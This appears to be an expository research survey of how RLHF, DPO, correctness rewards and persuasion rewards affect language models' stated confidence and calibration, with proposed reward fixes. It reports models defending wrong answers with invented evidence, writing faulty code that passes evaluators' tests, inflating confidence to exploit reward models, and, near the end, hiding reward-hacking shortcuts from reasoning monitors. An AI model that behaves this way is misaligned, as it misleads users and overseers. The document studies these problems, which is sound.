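Models may still be at some disadvantage when they argue against their beliefs, since they argued more persuasively for sides they already agreed with, although those sides may also have been easier to defend. The courtroom prosecutors, by contrast, kept inventing evidence even after training had made them nearly perfect at recognising invented evidence. $l$ is close to zero when the listener trusts every claim.

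The penalty for a false belief may also be close to zero for a model. Training doesn't penalize a sales model for a wrong private estimate unless it also rewards the model for forecasting demand or answering factual questions correctly. When $l$ and $D$ are both near zero, the theory doesn't predict whether the model's beliefs will follow its claims.

Developers could change that balance without meaning to. Suppose they add a lie detector to the sales training and subtract reward whenever it finds that the model has contradicted its own estimate. The model can avoid this penalty by making honest claims. But if "will" still sells more routers than "usually", the model gets more reward by saying "will" and raising its private estimate until the detector finds no contradiction. If developers also rewarded accurate private estimates, the model would lose some reward by inflating them.

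## Calibration after training on human preferences and graded answers

Most chatbots are never rewarded for selling anything, but nearly all go through RLHF, which rewards them for giving answers that human raters prefer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. If raters favour confident answers, RLHF works partly like persuasion training. But a rater who knows the answer or looks it up will usually reject a confident mistake, and some raters prefer a model that admits doubt.

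Even a slight preference for assurance can have a large effect. Suppose raters see the same router advice in two versions, one with "will" and one with "usually", and choose "will" 60% of the time. A reward model that matches their choices gives "will" a score 0.41 higher. The best compromise between a high score and the penalty for drifting from the starting model multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring version by

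$$e^{\Delta r/\beta},$$

where $\Delta r$ is the difference in scores and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. With $\beta=0.1$, a model that started out using each version half the time would end up writing "usually" less than 2% of the time. Raters who are almost indifferent can therefore produce a model that almost never hedges.

### Early comparisons

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, briefly tested a model after RLHF and found that the probabilities it assigned to answers looked very miscalibrated. This didn't surprise them, since reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward. A single correction, the same for every test, largely fixed the problem. It uses a number $T$, called the temperature, and replaces each option's probability $p_i$ with

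$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Kadavath and colleagues used a temperature of $T=2.5$, which turns a 99% probability for one of two options into 86%, and 90% into 71%. This correction never changes which option the model gives the highest probability. RLHF had made the model's probabilities too extreme but had preserved most of the information in them.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also found that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after post-training, the stage that includes RLHF, than before it. A loss of accuracy probably doesn't explain this, because the two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions.

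A model can also state its confidence in words or numbers. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested whether stated confidence is better calibrated than the model's probabilities. They first confirmed that RLHF generally made the probabilities of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model less well calibrated. Then, in finished models such as ChatGPT, they compared the percentage confidence a model stated with how often it gave its most common answer when asked the same question ten times.

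On trivia questions, ChatGPT's calibration error was 0.140 when its confidence was measured by how often it repeated an answer, and 0.068 when it stated a percentage. GPT-4's errors were 0.078 and 0.024, respectively. Stating a percentage removed a much smaller share of the error on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. GPT-4's error there fell from 0.445 to 0.350, and to 0.198 when it had to give four possible answers with a probability for each. Claude 1's stated percentages, however, were less well calibrated than its repetition rates on two of the three sets of questions.

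RLHF can damage one measure of confidence more than another. A model may give the same answer ten times out of ten and still state only 70% confidence in it. But Tian and colleagues didn't compare stated percentages before and after RLHF, so we can't tell from their results whether RLHF inflated those too.

Later comparisons cover direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of one small Mistral model. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the original model and a version trained only to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning) were better calibrated. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), a Llama model trained with DPO had a calibration error of 0.195. Adjusting the temperature,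 the simple correction that largely worked in 2022, removed less than half of this error, reducing it to 0.113. Further training aimed at calibration reduced it to 0.024.

### Do reward models favour confidence?

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of the problem in the reward model. They took about 3,000 pairs of better and worse answers and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the end. They chose the scores at random, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low, so the scores were unrelated to the answers' quality.

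They then gave reward models two copies of the same answer that differed only in the confidence score. In another test, they attached a high confidence score to the worse of two answers and a low one to the better answer. The percentages in the table count only the pairs in which the reward model had a preference.

| Reward model | Preferred high confidence on the better answer | Preferred high confidence on the worse answer | Preferred the worse answer, no scores added | Preferred the worse answer when it had the high score |
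|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 97% | 87% | 8% | 59% |
| Tulu 2, trained with DPO | 60% | 59% | 25% | 36% |
| Llama 3 reward model | 97% | 94% | 17% | 52% |

These models gave higher scores for confidence on bad answers almost as often as on good ones, where rewarding confidence is reasonable. Adding a random number at the end was enough to make ArmoRM score the worse answer higher most of the time.

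The source of the bias is less clear. Leng and colleagues point out that reward models' training data generally contains no requests for a confidence score, so raters can't have taught the models to prefer a confidence score of 9 to a 2. The models may have generalised from a preference for confident prose, or learned that a reply ending with a self-rating of 0 out of 10 is usually bad. Either way, a model trained on the biased reward can exploit it.

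### What happened to the trained models

Leng and colleagues tested published models from before and after preference training on questions that need common sense. The earlier versions gave a range of confidence scores, while the later ones mostly gave the highest. The researchers then ran RLHF themselves on a Llama and a Mistral model and tested both on six sets of questions, with and without written reasoning.

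The paper describes ordinary RLHF as making calibration worse, but its figures are more mixed. The Llama model's calibration error fell in nine of twelve comparisons. The Mistral model's error rose in eight of twelve, but only slightly, and its average error didn't change.

The Llama model's calibration error fell because it answered more questions correctly. On school mathematics problems with written reasoning, its accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and its calibration error fell from 0.437 to 0.257. If the model was overconfident at every level of confidence it used, its average stated confidence was its accuracy plus its calibration error. That gives 98.5% before RLHF and 99.6% after. The same estimate rises in all 24 comparisons across the two models, by about one percentage point on average. RLHF therefore seems to have slightly raised both models' stated confidence, but the Llama model's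 accuracy rose by more, so it became less overconfident.

In those runs, the models didn't state their confidence during training. Leng and colleagues also ran a version in which a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a confidence score, and the ordinary reward model judged the whole reply, including the score. The table shows the Llama model's average results over all twelve tests and includes two corrected forms of training.

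| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Estimated stated confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 54.9% | 0.387 | 94% | 0.56 |
| RLHF without confidence scores | 59.2% | 0.355 | 95% | 0.56 |
| RLHF with confidence scores, ordinary reward model | 58.8% | 0.403 | 99% | 0.52 |
| RLHF with confidence scores, corrected reward model | 60.2% | 0.315 | 92% | 0.56 |
| RLHF with confidence scores, corrected reward calculation | 59.7% | 0.271 | 87% | 0.56 |

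When the reward applied to the stated score, the Llama model came to state almost complete certainty, and its scores were little help in telling right answers from wrong ones. The Mistral model changed in the same direction but much less. These results are the most direct evidence that a reward for approval can inflate a model's self-assessment. A sales model that has to tell customers how sure it is could learn the same habit. But the test questions asked for confidence in the same format as the training prompts, so the results don't show whether the inflation would carry over to a private question worded differently.

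### Two corrections to the reward

One correction retrains the reward model. Leng and colleagues made four copies of each pair, giving both the better answer $y_c$ and the worse answer $y_r$ a high score $h$ and a low score $l$. They then minimised

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(R(y_c,h)-R(y_c,l)\bigr)-\log\sigma\bigl(R(y_r,l)-R(y_r,h)\bigr),$$

where $R$ is the reward and $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. The loss is small when the reward model prefers confidence on the better answer and doubt on the worse one. After this training, the Llama reward model preferred high confidence on 64% of better answers and 38% of worse ones, down from 97% and 94%. It was about as good as before at telling better answers from worse ones.

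The other correction leaves the reward model alone. The system removes the confidence score from the reply, gets the reward $\hat r$ for the rest, and compares it with a running average $\bar r$ of recent rewards. With $s$ as the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the model receives

$$r=\hat r+2(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5).$$

If an answer earns one point more than average, stating full confidence adds another point and stating none subtracts one. If it earns one point less than average, stating full confidence subtracts a point and stating none adds one. This penalizes high confidence in a poor answer, but it isn't a proper scoring rule. Because $s$ enters the formula only as a multiplier, a model maximizes its expected reward by stating 100% when its answer's expected score is even slightly above average, and 0% otherwise. Leng and colleagues' short training run lowered average confidence,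 but a longer one might push the model's stated confidence to 0% or 100%.

Both corrections reduced calibration error without reducing accuracy, and the models did about as well on tests of general conversation as they did after ordinary RLHF. The corrections also improved the Llama model's discrimination compared with the run in which the ordinary reward model judged confidence scores, but only back to its level before RLHF. A version of the first correction for DPO did better, reducing the Mistral model's average calibration error from 0.36 to 0.22 and raising its AUROC from 0.56 to 0.63.

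Neither correction requires knowing the right answers. This makes them easier to apply, but it also means they treat the answer raters prefer as correct. If raters prefer a persuasive mistake, both corrections train the model to be confident in it.

### When raters approve wrong answers

Wen and colleagues studied such mistakes by training a small Llama model to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for its choice. They also trained a model to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

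After RLHF, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' work, depending on the task and the reward, but the work was hardly more accurate. On story questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF with a task-specific reward, people accepted 41% of its answers before training and 65% after. The trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model, whose reward depended on passing two simple tests, learned to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests and were harder to read.

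In their ICLR Blogposts post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code for the story task. The code cut the stories so short that the model lacked the information it needed for about 87% of the questions. The reward model never received the stories, so it could score arguments only on how plausible they sounded. When they repeated the original training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

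They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer Llama model and let it reason in writing. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They did this for only one of the story task's two rewards and didn't repeat the tests with people. They accept that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF.

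The flaws make the story task more like persuasion training. A model that couldn't know the answer had to convince a judge that couldn't check it, much as the courtroom prosecutors faced a juror that trusted all evidence. On this reading, reward for approval produced persuasive errors when the judge couldn't check answers against the story, and better answers when it could. Neither team asked the models how likely their answers were to be right, so the results only concern how convincing the text was.

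### Rewards for correct answers

Developers also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. The reward depends on whether the answer is correct, not on whether it persuades a rater. If this training also produces overconfidence, persuasion isn't the only cause.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, argue that it does. Supervised fine-tuning rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its data. Suppose that a certain kind of question has answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time, and nothing in the question helps to tell which. If the model gives A a probability of $q$, its average loss in supervised fine-tuning is

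$$-0.6\log q-0.4\log(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q=0.6$. This logarithmic score is another proper scoring rule. In reinforcement learning with one point for a correct answer, the model's average reward is

$$0.6q+0.4(1-q)=0.4+0.2q,$$

which is highest at $q=1$. The model does best by always answering A, so its probability for A no longer shows how often A is right.

A penalty for drifting from the starting model limits this in principle, but developers often make it small. Xie and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.001. In the example, the reward for A is 0.2 higher than for B, so with that weight the best balance between reward and penalty multiplies the odds of A by $e^{200}$. Training would stop long before the odds rose that far, but the penalty would do little to slow the rise.

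Xie and colleagues tested this with a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. They trained separate copies on the same questions with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and DPO. On multiple-choice questions, they measured confidence as the probability the model gave its chosen option. On open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No".

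| Version of the model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.81 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.88 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.81 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.79 |

According to the paper's summary, reinforcement learning and DPO "degraded" the reliability of the model's confidence. They did much worse than supervised fine-tuning but still reduced the calibration error relative to the starting model, a reduction Xie and colleagues attribute to higher accuracy.

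The starting model had been through reinforcement learning before its release. The experiment therefore shows that supervised fine-tuning can repair a model's calibration afterwards, and that more reinforcement learning doesn't. It can't show that reinforcement learning caused the original problem, because that would require testing a copy from before that stage. The supervised fine-tuning data also helped directly, because it included the model's own answers, each correctly marked as right or wrong.

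Xie and colleagues sorted the answers to trivia questions into ten equal groups by confidence. The table gives the model's average confidence in five of the middle groups, followed by the share of answers that were correct.

| Group, from least to most confident | Starting model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 23%, 24% correct | 23%, 15% correct | 0%, 17% correct |
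| Fourth | 98%, 34% correct | 31%, 23% correct | 0%, 30% correct |
| Fifth | 100%, 45% correct | 46%, 44% correct | 1%, 44% correct |
| Sixth | 100%, 59% correct | 64%, 64% correct | 96%, 67% correct |
| Seventh | 100%, 74% correct | 78%, 81% correct | 100%, 79% correct |

After reinforcement learning, the model was almost certain an answer was wrong when its chance of being right was below half, and almost certain it was right when the chance was above half. This happened because the model earned a point for correctly saying "Yes" or "No", so its best strategy was to put all its probability on whichever was more likely.

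On trivia questions, training on human preferences and graded answers made the model's confidence too extreme, but not too high on average. Its average confidence fell from 72% to 50%, while its accuracy stayed at 54%. But on multiple-choice questions, the model stayed close to 100% confident and remained overconfident.

A model's confidence in claims that are probably false could help distinguish the two causes. A reward for correct self-assessment pushes that confidence towards zero, while a persuasion reward should raise it, if it affects self-assessment at all. For example, suppose a router fixes a certain fault only 20% of the time. If training made a sales model more confident that the router would fix the fault, a reward for accuracy would be an unlikely explanation.

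### Forecasts of success on coding tasks

The tests so far concern whether an answer is right, but a model can also forecast whether it will complete a task, much as the debaters bet on winning. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to make such forecasts for 1,140 short programming tasks before trying them. Every model overestimated how many it would solve, though most predicted which ones better than chance. Overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose among the Claude models, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

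Barkan and colleagues then offered each model nine contracts in a row, each paying a dollar if the model solved a programming task and costing it a dollar if it failed. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. A model with a chance $p$ of success makes $2p-1$ dollars per contract on average, so one that wrongly estimates its chance at 80% every time would accept every contract, predicting an average gain of 60 cents, and make nothing. A model that predicted exactly which tasks it could solve would accept only those contracts and make 50 cents per contract offered.

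Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned from its failures. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 accepted nearly as many offers as before and made almost nothing. Every model continued to overestimate its chances of success. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's forecasts fell much less than its acceptance rate, which suggests that it had mainly become more averse to risk.

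All the models made roughly sensible decisions about which contracts to take, given their own forecasts. Their poor results came from the forecasts. If the models had produced these numbers only for show, there would be no reason to expect their choices to match them. The forecasts therefore seem to reflect estimates that the models also acted on.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 100 harder tasks. Each task was a change to a real software project that required edits to several files. For each model, one copy did the work, and other copies estimated the chance of success at different stages.

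| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Forecast before the work began | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Forecast three-quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Estimate after reviewing the finished work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Gemini's reviewers put the chance of success at 77% on average, but only 22% of the attempts had worked. In all three models, forecasts made before the work began separated successes from failures slightly better than reviews of the finished work did, though the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution reassures the reviewer. In one case, the advance estimate was 45% because the task depended on a detail that was hard to find out. After seeing a tidy solution, a reviewer raised the estimate to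 82%, but the solution failed.

Claude's forecast fell below its actual success rate late in the work, so overconfidence isn't universal. But this drop in confidence didn't help identify failures, because it averaged 46 percentage points in successful attempts and 38 in failed ones. In Barkan and colleagues' test on longer tasks, Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. The two studies used different models, tasks and questions, and Kaddour and colleagues' prompt told the estimator to look for signs of confusion, which may have encouraged doubt.

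Asking reviewers to find bugs before giving an estimate reduced overconfidence in all three models. For GPT, it lowered estimates by about the same amount whether the work was good or bad, so it improved calibration but not discrimination between the two. A statistical correction of the original estimates improved calibration far more, with a calibration error of 0.01 instead of 0.30. For Gemini and Claude, estimates fell more for failed work than for successful work. That would be an improvement in judgment, but with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance. The search for bugs also more than doubled the cost of each review, from 23 to 52 cents.

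Models favouring their own solutions doesn't explain the results. In a smaller comparison, both GPT and Gemini rated GPT's solutions higher than Gemini's.

### What finished models can't show

None of these forecasts can be traced to a particular stage of training, because Kaddour and colleagues, like Barkan and colleagues, tested only finished models. Before its release, a model learns from a collection of text, imitates good answers, and goes through reinforcement learning with rewards from human preferences, checked answers or both. Its overconfidence could come from raters who liked confident-sounding answers, from rewards for correct code, or from text in which people describe successful repairs more often than failed ones.

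How overconfident a model looks also depends on the choice of tasks. Researchers prefer benchmarks that models often fail, because good models get similar scores on easy ones. A model that gave itself a 70% chance of success on every task would look badly overconfident on Kaddour and colleagues' tasks and underconfident on tasks that it solved 90% of the time. To find the cause of overconfidence, researchers would need to ask the same questions about easy and hard tasks to copies of a model saved after each stage of training. Developers have those copies but seldom release them.

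Newer results also show that how overconfident a model appears depends on what it is asked to rate. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.0 Flash, attempt 38 kinds of task. After each attempt, the models rated their confidence, ability, effort and other things from 1 to 10. Confidence ratings were persistently too high in both small and large models. Effort ratings were less optimistic, and both effort and ability ratings usually predicted mistakes at least as well as confidence did. On standard tasks, the most useful single rating improved AUROC over confidence by about 0.10 in closed models and 0.08 in open ones.

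So the models' self-reports contained information about failure that their confidence ratings left out. This may be because people reward a model for sounding sure, but not particularly for saying that a task was easy. Bhattacharyya and colleagues didn't compare stages of training, so this is a guess. It would be easy to test in the router shop by asking the sales model, before and after training, how sure it is of its advice and how hard the customer's problem was to diagnose.

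## Methods for training and testing calibrated confidence

When developers know the right answers, they can reward a model directly for stating its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this with RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons about a question, answers it, discusses what could be wrong with the answer, and then states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. Its reward is

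$$r=z-(q-z)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model therefore earns a point for a correct answer and loses the squared error of its stated confidence. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p-\bigl[(q-p)^2+p(1-p)\bigr]=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

Whatever answer the model gives, it maximizes its average reward by stating $q=p$, which yields $p^2$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer it rates most likely to be correct. With a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% confidence yields an average reward of 0.36, while stating 100% yields 0.20. If the reward counted only correct answers, both would yield 0.60.

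Rewarding calibration alone can favor deliberately wrong answers. A model could give an answer it knows is wrong, state 0% confidence and receive no penalty, while an honest answer with 60% confidence would receive an average penalty of 0.24. RLCR also rewards correctness, so the honest answer receives 0.36 on average and the deliberately wrong one receives 0. Some proper scoring rules don't preserve this advantage. With the logarithmic score in place of the squared error, the honest answer receives about −0.07 on average, which is worse than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer. Damani and colleagues prove that a proper scoring rule avoids this problem if its penalties are bounded and the reward for a correct answer is large enough.

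The researchers trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. In two-thirds of the training questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs the model needed, so the model often had good reason to doubt its answer. They trained other copies on mathematics. The table compares RLCR with reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness.

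| Trained on | Version | Accuracy, same subject | Calibration error, same subject | Accuracy, other subjects | Calibration error, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Starting model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Starting model | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
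| Mathematics | Correctness reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

In MIT's news article about the research, *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, co-lead author Isha Puri says that ordinary reinforcement learning "actively hurts" calibration. Calibration error did rise, by 0.06 and 0.04, on subjects the models weren't trained on, but it fell on the subject they were trained on because accuracy rose more than confidence. The models trained only for correctness seem to have stated nearly 100% confidence in every answer, since their accuracy and calibration error add up to about 1 in every test.

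RLCR's advantage comes mainly from the reward. When Damani and colleagues asked the HotpotQA model trained with the correctness reward to discuss its doubts before stating its confidence, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without that discussion. But its error on other subjects was still large, at 0.21, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

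### The price in accuracy

In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) later found that RLCR can make a model less accurate. They trained three models on mathematics. Compared with the correctness reward, RLCR lowered accuracy on mathematics from 56.9% to 54.8% in the Qwen model that Damani and colleagues had used, from 59.5% to 52.1% in a Llama model, and by only 0.6 points in a newer Qwen model. Calibration improved in all three.

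One possible reason is that RLCR rewards improvement less on problems the model usually fails. Under its formula, raising the chance of a correct answer from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 to the reward, compared with 0.10 for the correctness reward. This difference would matter most on difficult competition problems, which Lee and Lee included in their tests.

Their own method recovers much of the lost accuracy. The model states its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. If the answer is wrong, the model loses reward for being confident in its reasoning, and if the answer is right, it loses reward for any gap between the two confidence figures. Accuracy on mathematics recovered to 56.5% in the older Qwen model and 56.7% in the Llama model. On other subjects, the two models' calibration errors fell from 0.20 to 0.16 and from 0.28 to 0.19, respectively.

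However, the extra penalties reward understating confidence. If both penalties had a weight of 1, a model with a 60% chance of being right would score best by stating about 48%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from lowering every confidence figure. In both models, AUROC on other subjects was the same as with RLCR, so stated confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

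### Confidence that follows the reasoning

Many firms use models to choose between fixed options, such as "safe" and "unsafe", and treat the probability a model assigns to its chosen word as its confidence. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) studied why ordinary reinforcement learning leaves this probability close to 100%.

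When three Qwen3 models were sampled 64 times per question, between 94.6% and 99.9% of the replies gave the final decision a probability above 0.99. Reinforcement learning can only make some of a model's existing replies more common, and almost none of these models' replies expressed doubt.

Yaldiz and colleagues then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning that had led to a different decision on another question. The model switched to that decision in 92% to 100% of cases, and still gave its answer a probability close to 1. They conclude that the last word only restates the conclusion of the reasoning before it. Its probability measures how clearly the reasoning points to an option, not how likely that option is to be right.

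If a sales model writes its pitch first and bases its stated probability on that text, a confident pitch will lead it to state a confident probability, even if it would have given an accurate one before writing the pitch.

One method trains the decision word separately from the reasoning. Training moves the decision's probability towards 100% when it is right, and moves the options towards equal probabilities when it is wrong. Calibration error was lower than with ordinary reinforcement learning in all twelve comparisons, by 3 to 8.4 percentage points. Accuracy was also lower in four of the twelve, by 2.7 points at most. Supervised fine-tuning was still better calibrated than this method in nine of them, though usually less accurate.

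The method can't fully calibrate a model, because its confidence targets are too high. With two options, the target is 100% for a right decision and 50% for a wrong one. For decisions that are right 60% of the time, the average target is $0.6\times100\%+0.4\times50\%=80\%$.

### What the listener hears

An accurate confidence estimate doesn't help a customer who sees only the sales pitch, so an early method, LACIE, trained models according to what a listener concluded. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had one model answer trivia questions and another decide whether to accept each answer. They deleted the answer itself from the text, so the listener had to judge by how the rest of the response sounded. Before training, models often supported wrong answers with invented details, such as a memory of seeing a film in the cinema.

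Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained three models with direct preference optimisation on about 14,000 pairs of better and worse replies. Replies ranked highest when the listener accepted a right answer or rejected a wrong one, lower when the listener rejected a right answer, and lowest when the listener accepted a wrong one.

When people judged answers to 100 trivia questions, they accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from the trained model, without rejecting significantly more right ones. The model hedged more or said it didn't know when it was likely to be wrong, and used a more authoritative tone and more detail when it was right. It also became more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions that was not part of its training.

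LACIE in effect rewards persuasion only when the speaker is right, but it teaches the speaker to sort answers into two groups, those to present convincingly and those to present with doubt. Suppose it gave 1 point when the listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one, 0 for rejecting a right one and −1 for accepting a wrong one. (LACIE itself uses only the ranking of these outcomes.) A speaker with probability $p$ of being right would average $2p-1$ points by sounding convincing and $1-p$ by sounding doubtful. It should therefore sound convincing whenever $p$ is above two-thirds, and just as convincing at 70% as at 95%, though a customer deciding whether to spend a lot of money would want to know the difference.

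Matching the wording to the probability allows finer distinctions. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, built a dictionary of hedging phrases and had several models rate how confident each phrase made a statement sound. Their system estimates the confidence of a finished reply and corrects that estimate using questions with known answers. It then looks up phrases that convey the corrected figure, and another model uses them to rewrite the reply. In the router example, that model might replace "will" with "probably".

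The dictionary stores a range of readings for each phrase because readers interpret hedges differently. Yeh and colleagues also measure how much readers would have to change their minds on learning the truth, giving more weight to readings they agree on. Lower scores are better. Wrong statements that readers agreed sounded confident scored 2.93, compared with 0.49 for wrong statements that sounded fairly confident but divided readers.

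Across five open models, rewriting improved this measure by up to 66% and calibration by up to 58% on the kinds of question used to fit the correction. The readers were other models, though, and customers may interpret "probably" differently. If the original text sounds equally sure of everything, the correction can lower the confidence of every claim to the average success rate, but it can't identify which claims are weak. The system can use other signals of confidence, such as the probabilities the model assigns to its words, but persuasion training might distort those too.

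### Debaters with calibrated confidence

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained debaters to state calibrated confidence. The debaters work together to find the right answer rather than trying to persuade a judge. Each gives an answer with a confidence from 0 to 10, reads what the others wrote, and may then revise its answer.

One method starts from a mathematical result about debates among identical models that give every answer the same weight. The expected probability that a model answers correctly stays the same from round to round, so debate doesn't improve accuracy on average. Weighting answers by confidence can change this. Suppose three debaters give a wrong answer with confidence 3 and two give the right answer with confidence 8. A majority vote chooses the wrong answer, but a confidence-weighted vote chooses the right one by 16 points to 9.

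For sharing confidence to work in a debate, debaters must be more confident when they are right, and the others must take that confidence into account. Zhu and colleagues reward each debater for correct answers and for accurate confidence, including in rounds where it has read the others' confidence ratings. They use the logarithmic score, which can reward deliberate mistakes. But the eleven-point confidence scale limits the penalty, so a large enough reward for correct answers avoids the problem.

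The trained debaters, who also started from a more varied set of answers, beat ordinary debate and majority voting on six sets of questions. This result depends on the debaters sharing a goal. If each debater were rewarded whenever the group adopted its answer, every debater would do best to state a confidence of 10, and the confidence scores would no longer help the group choose an answer.

### Adding accuracy to a persuasion reward

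A shop that wants both sales and honest confidence could charge the model for errors once the outcome is known. Suppose again that the customer agrees with probability $c$, the confidence in the pitch. The shop pays 1 for agreement and later subtracts $m$ times the squared error of $c$. The expected reward,

$$c-m\bigl[(c-p)^2+p(1-p)\bigr],$$

is highest at $c=p+1/(2m)$, or at 100% if that is lower. With $m=5$, the model overstates every claim by ten percentage points until it reaches certainty, so it says 70% for the router. This is better than the earlier penalty on false claims, which exaggerated some claims and understated others, but the exaggeration never quite disappears.

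It also grows quickly if the shop learns few outcomes. If the shop hears back from only one customer in ten, the effective penalty falls from 5 to 0.5, and the model does best by claiming certainty. The shop would need $m=50$ to bring it back to ten points. Simulated customers would help, since a program can decide at once whether the router worked, even for customers who didn't buy. This delayed penalty is a proposal. In the courtroom experiment, the penalties on manipulative tactics came right after the argument and didn't depend on how the case turned out.

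A shop could instead ask the model for a separate estimate that the customer doesn't see, and score it with the Brier score. The estimate then can't affect the sale, so training doesn't reward the model for inflating it, whatever the weight. If the shop showed customers the estimate and rewarded the resulting sales, training would again reward inflating it. The shop could avoid this by showing customers the estimate only after training had finished.

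RLCR provides evidence that models can learn to report their confidence accurately, but this evidence doesn't cover training that also rewards persuasion. A model that reports its confidence honestly may still make dishonest pitches. The courtroom prosecutors, for example, kept inventing evidence after they had learned to recognise invented evidence.

The same approach can train a seller to forecast its own success, using the RLCR formula with $z=1$ for a sale. The seller's average reward is highest when it forecasts its true chance of success, $p$. That reward is $p^2$, so the seller also gains by selling more. But if accuracy is given too much weight, the seller can do better by failing on purpose. For example, if the squared error counted five times as much as a sale, a seller with a 30% chance would average −0.75 even with an honest forecast, while one that ruined the conversation and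 forecast 0% would score 0.

The shop could also reward the model for leaving the customer with an accurate belief. Suppose a router has a 60% chance of working, but the customer thinks the chance is 30%. Persuading the customer that it is 60% lowers the expected squared error of their belief from 0.33 to 0.24. Persuading them that it is 95% raises the error to 0.36, which is worse than if the model had said nothing. LACIE applies a version of this idea and has been tested on trivia questions, with a listener who accepts or rejects each answer instead of giving a percentage.

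A related proposal is to train the listener model as well. After each conversation, it would receive feedback on whether the claim was true and adjust how much weight it gives to words like "will", so overconfident claims would gradually stop persuading it.

All these designs need someone to establish what is true, but persuasion often concerns questions without a checkable answer, such as whether a tax is fair. A developer can still score the factual claims within an argument. But a model that loses reward only for checkable errors may learn to avoid checkable claims, for example by replacing "fixes dropped calls" with "a superb choice for a busy home". The model's forecasts of whether it will persuade a listener can still be tested on these topics, because the listener's response is known.

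### When a penalty only changes the words

Penalising what a model writes can hide a problem without fixing it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking (here, taking shortcuts to get the reward) also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

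In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that the pressure on the reasoning had caused the model to stop mentioning them.

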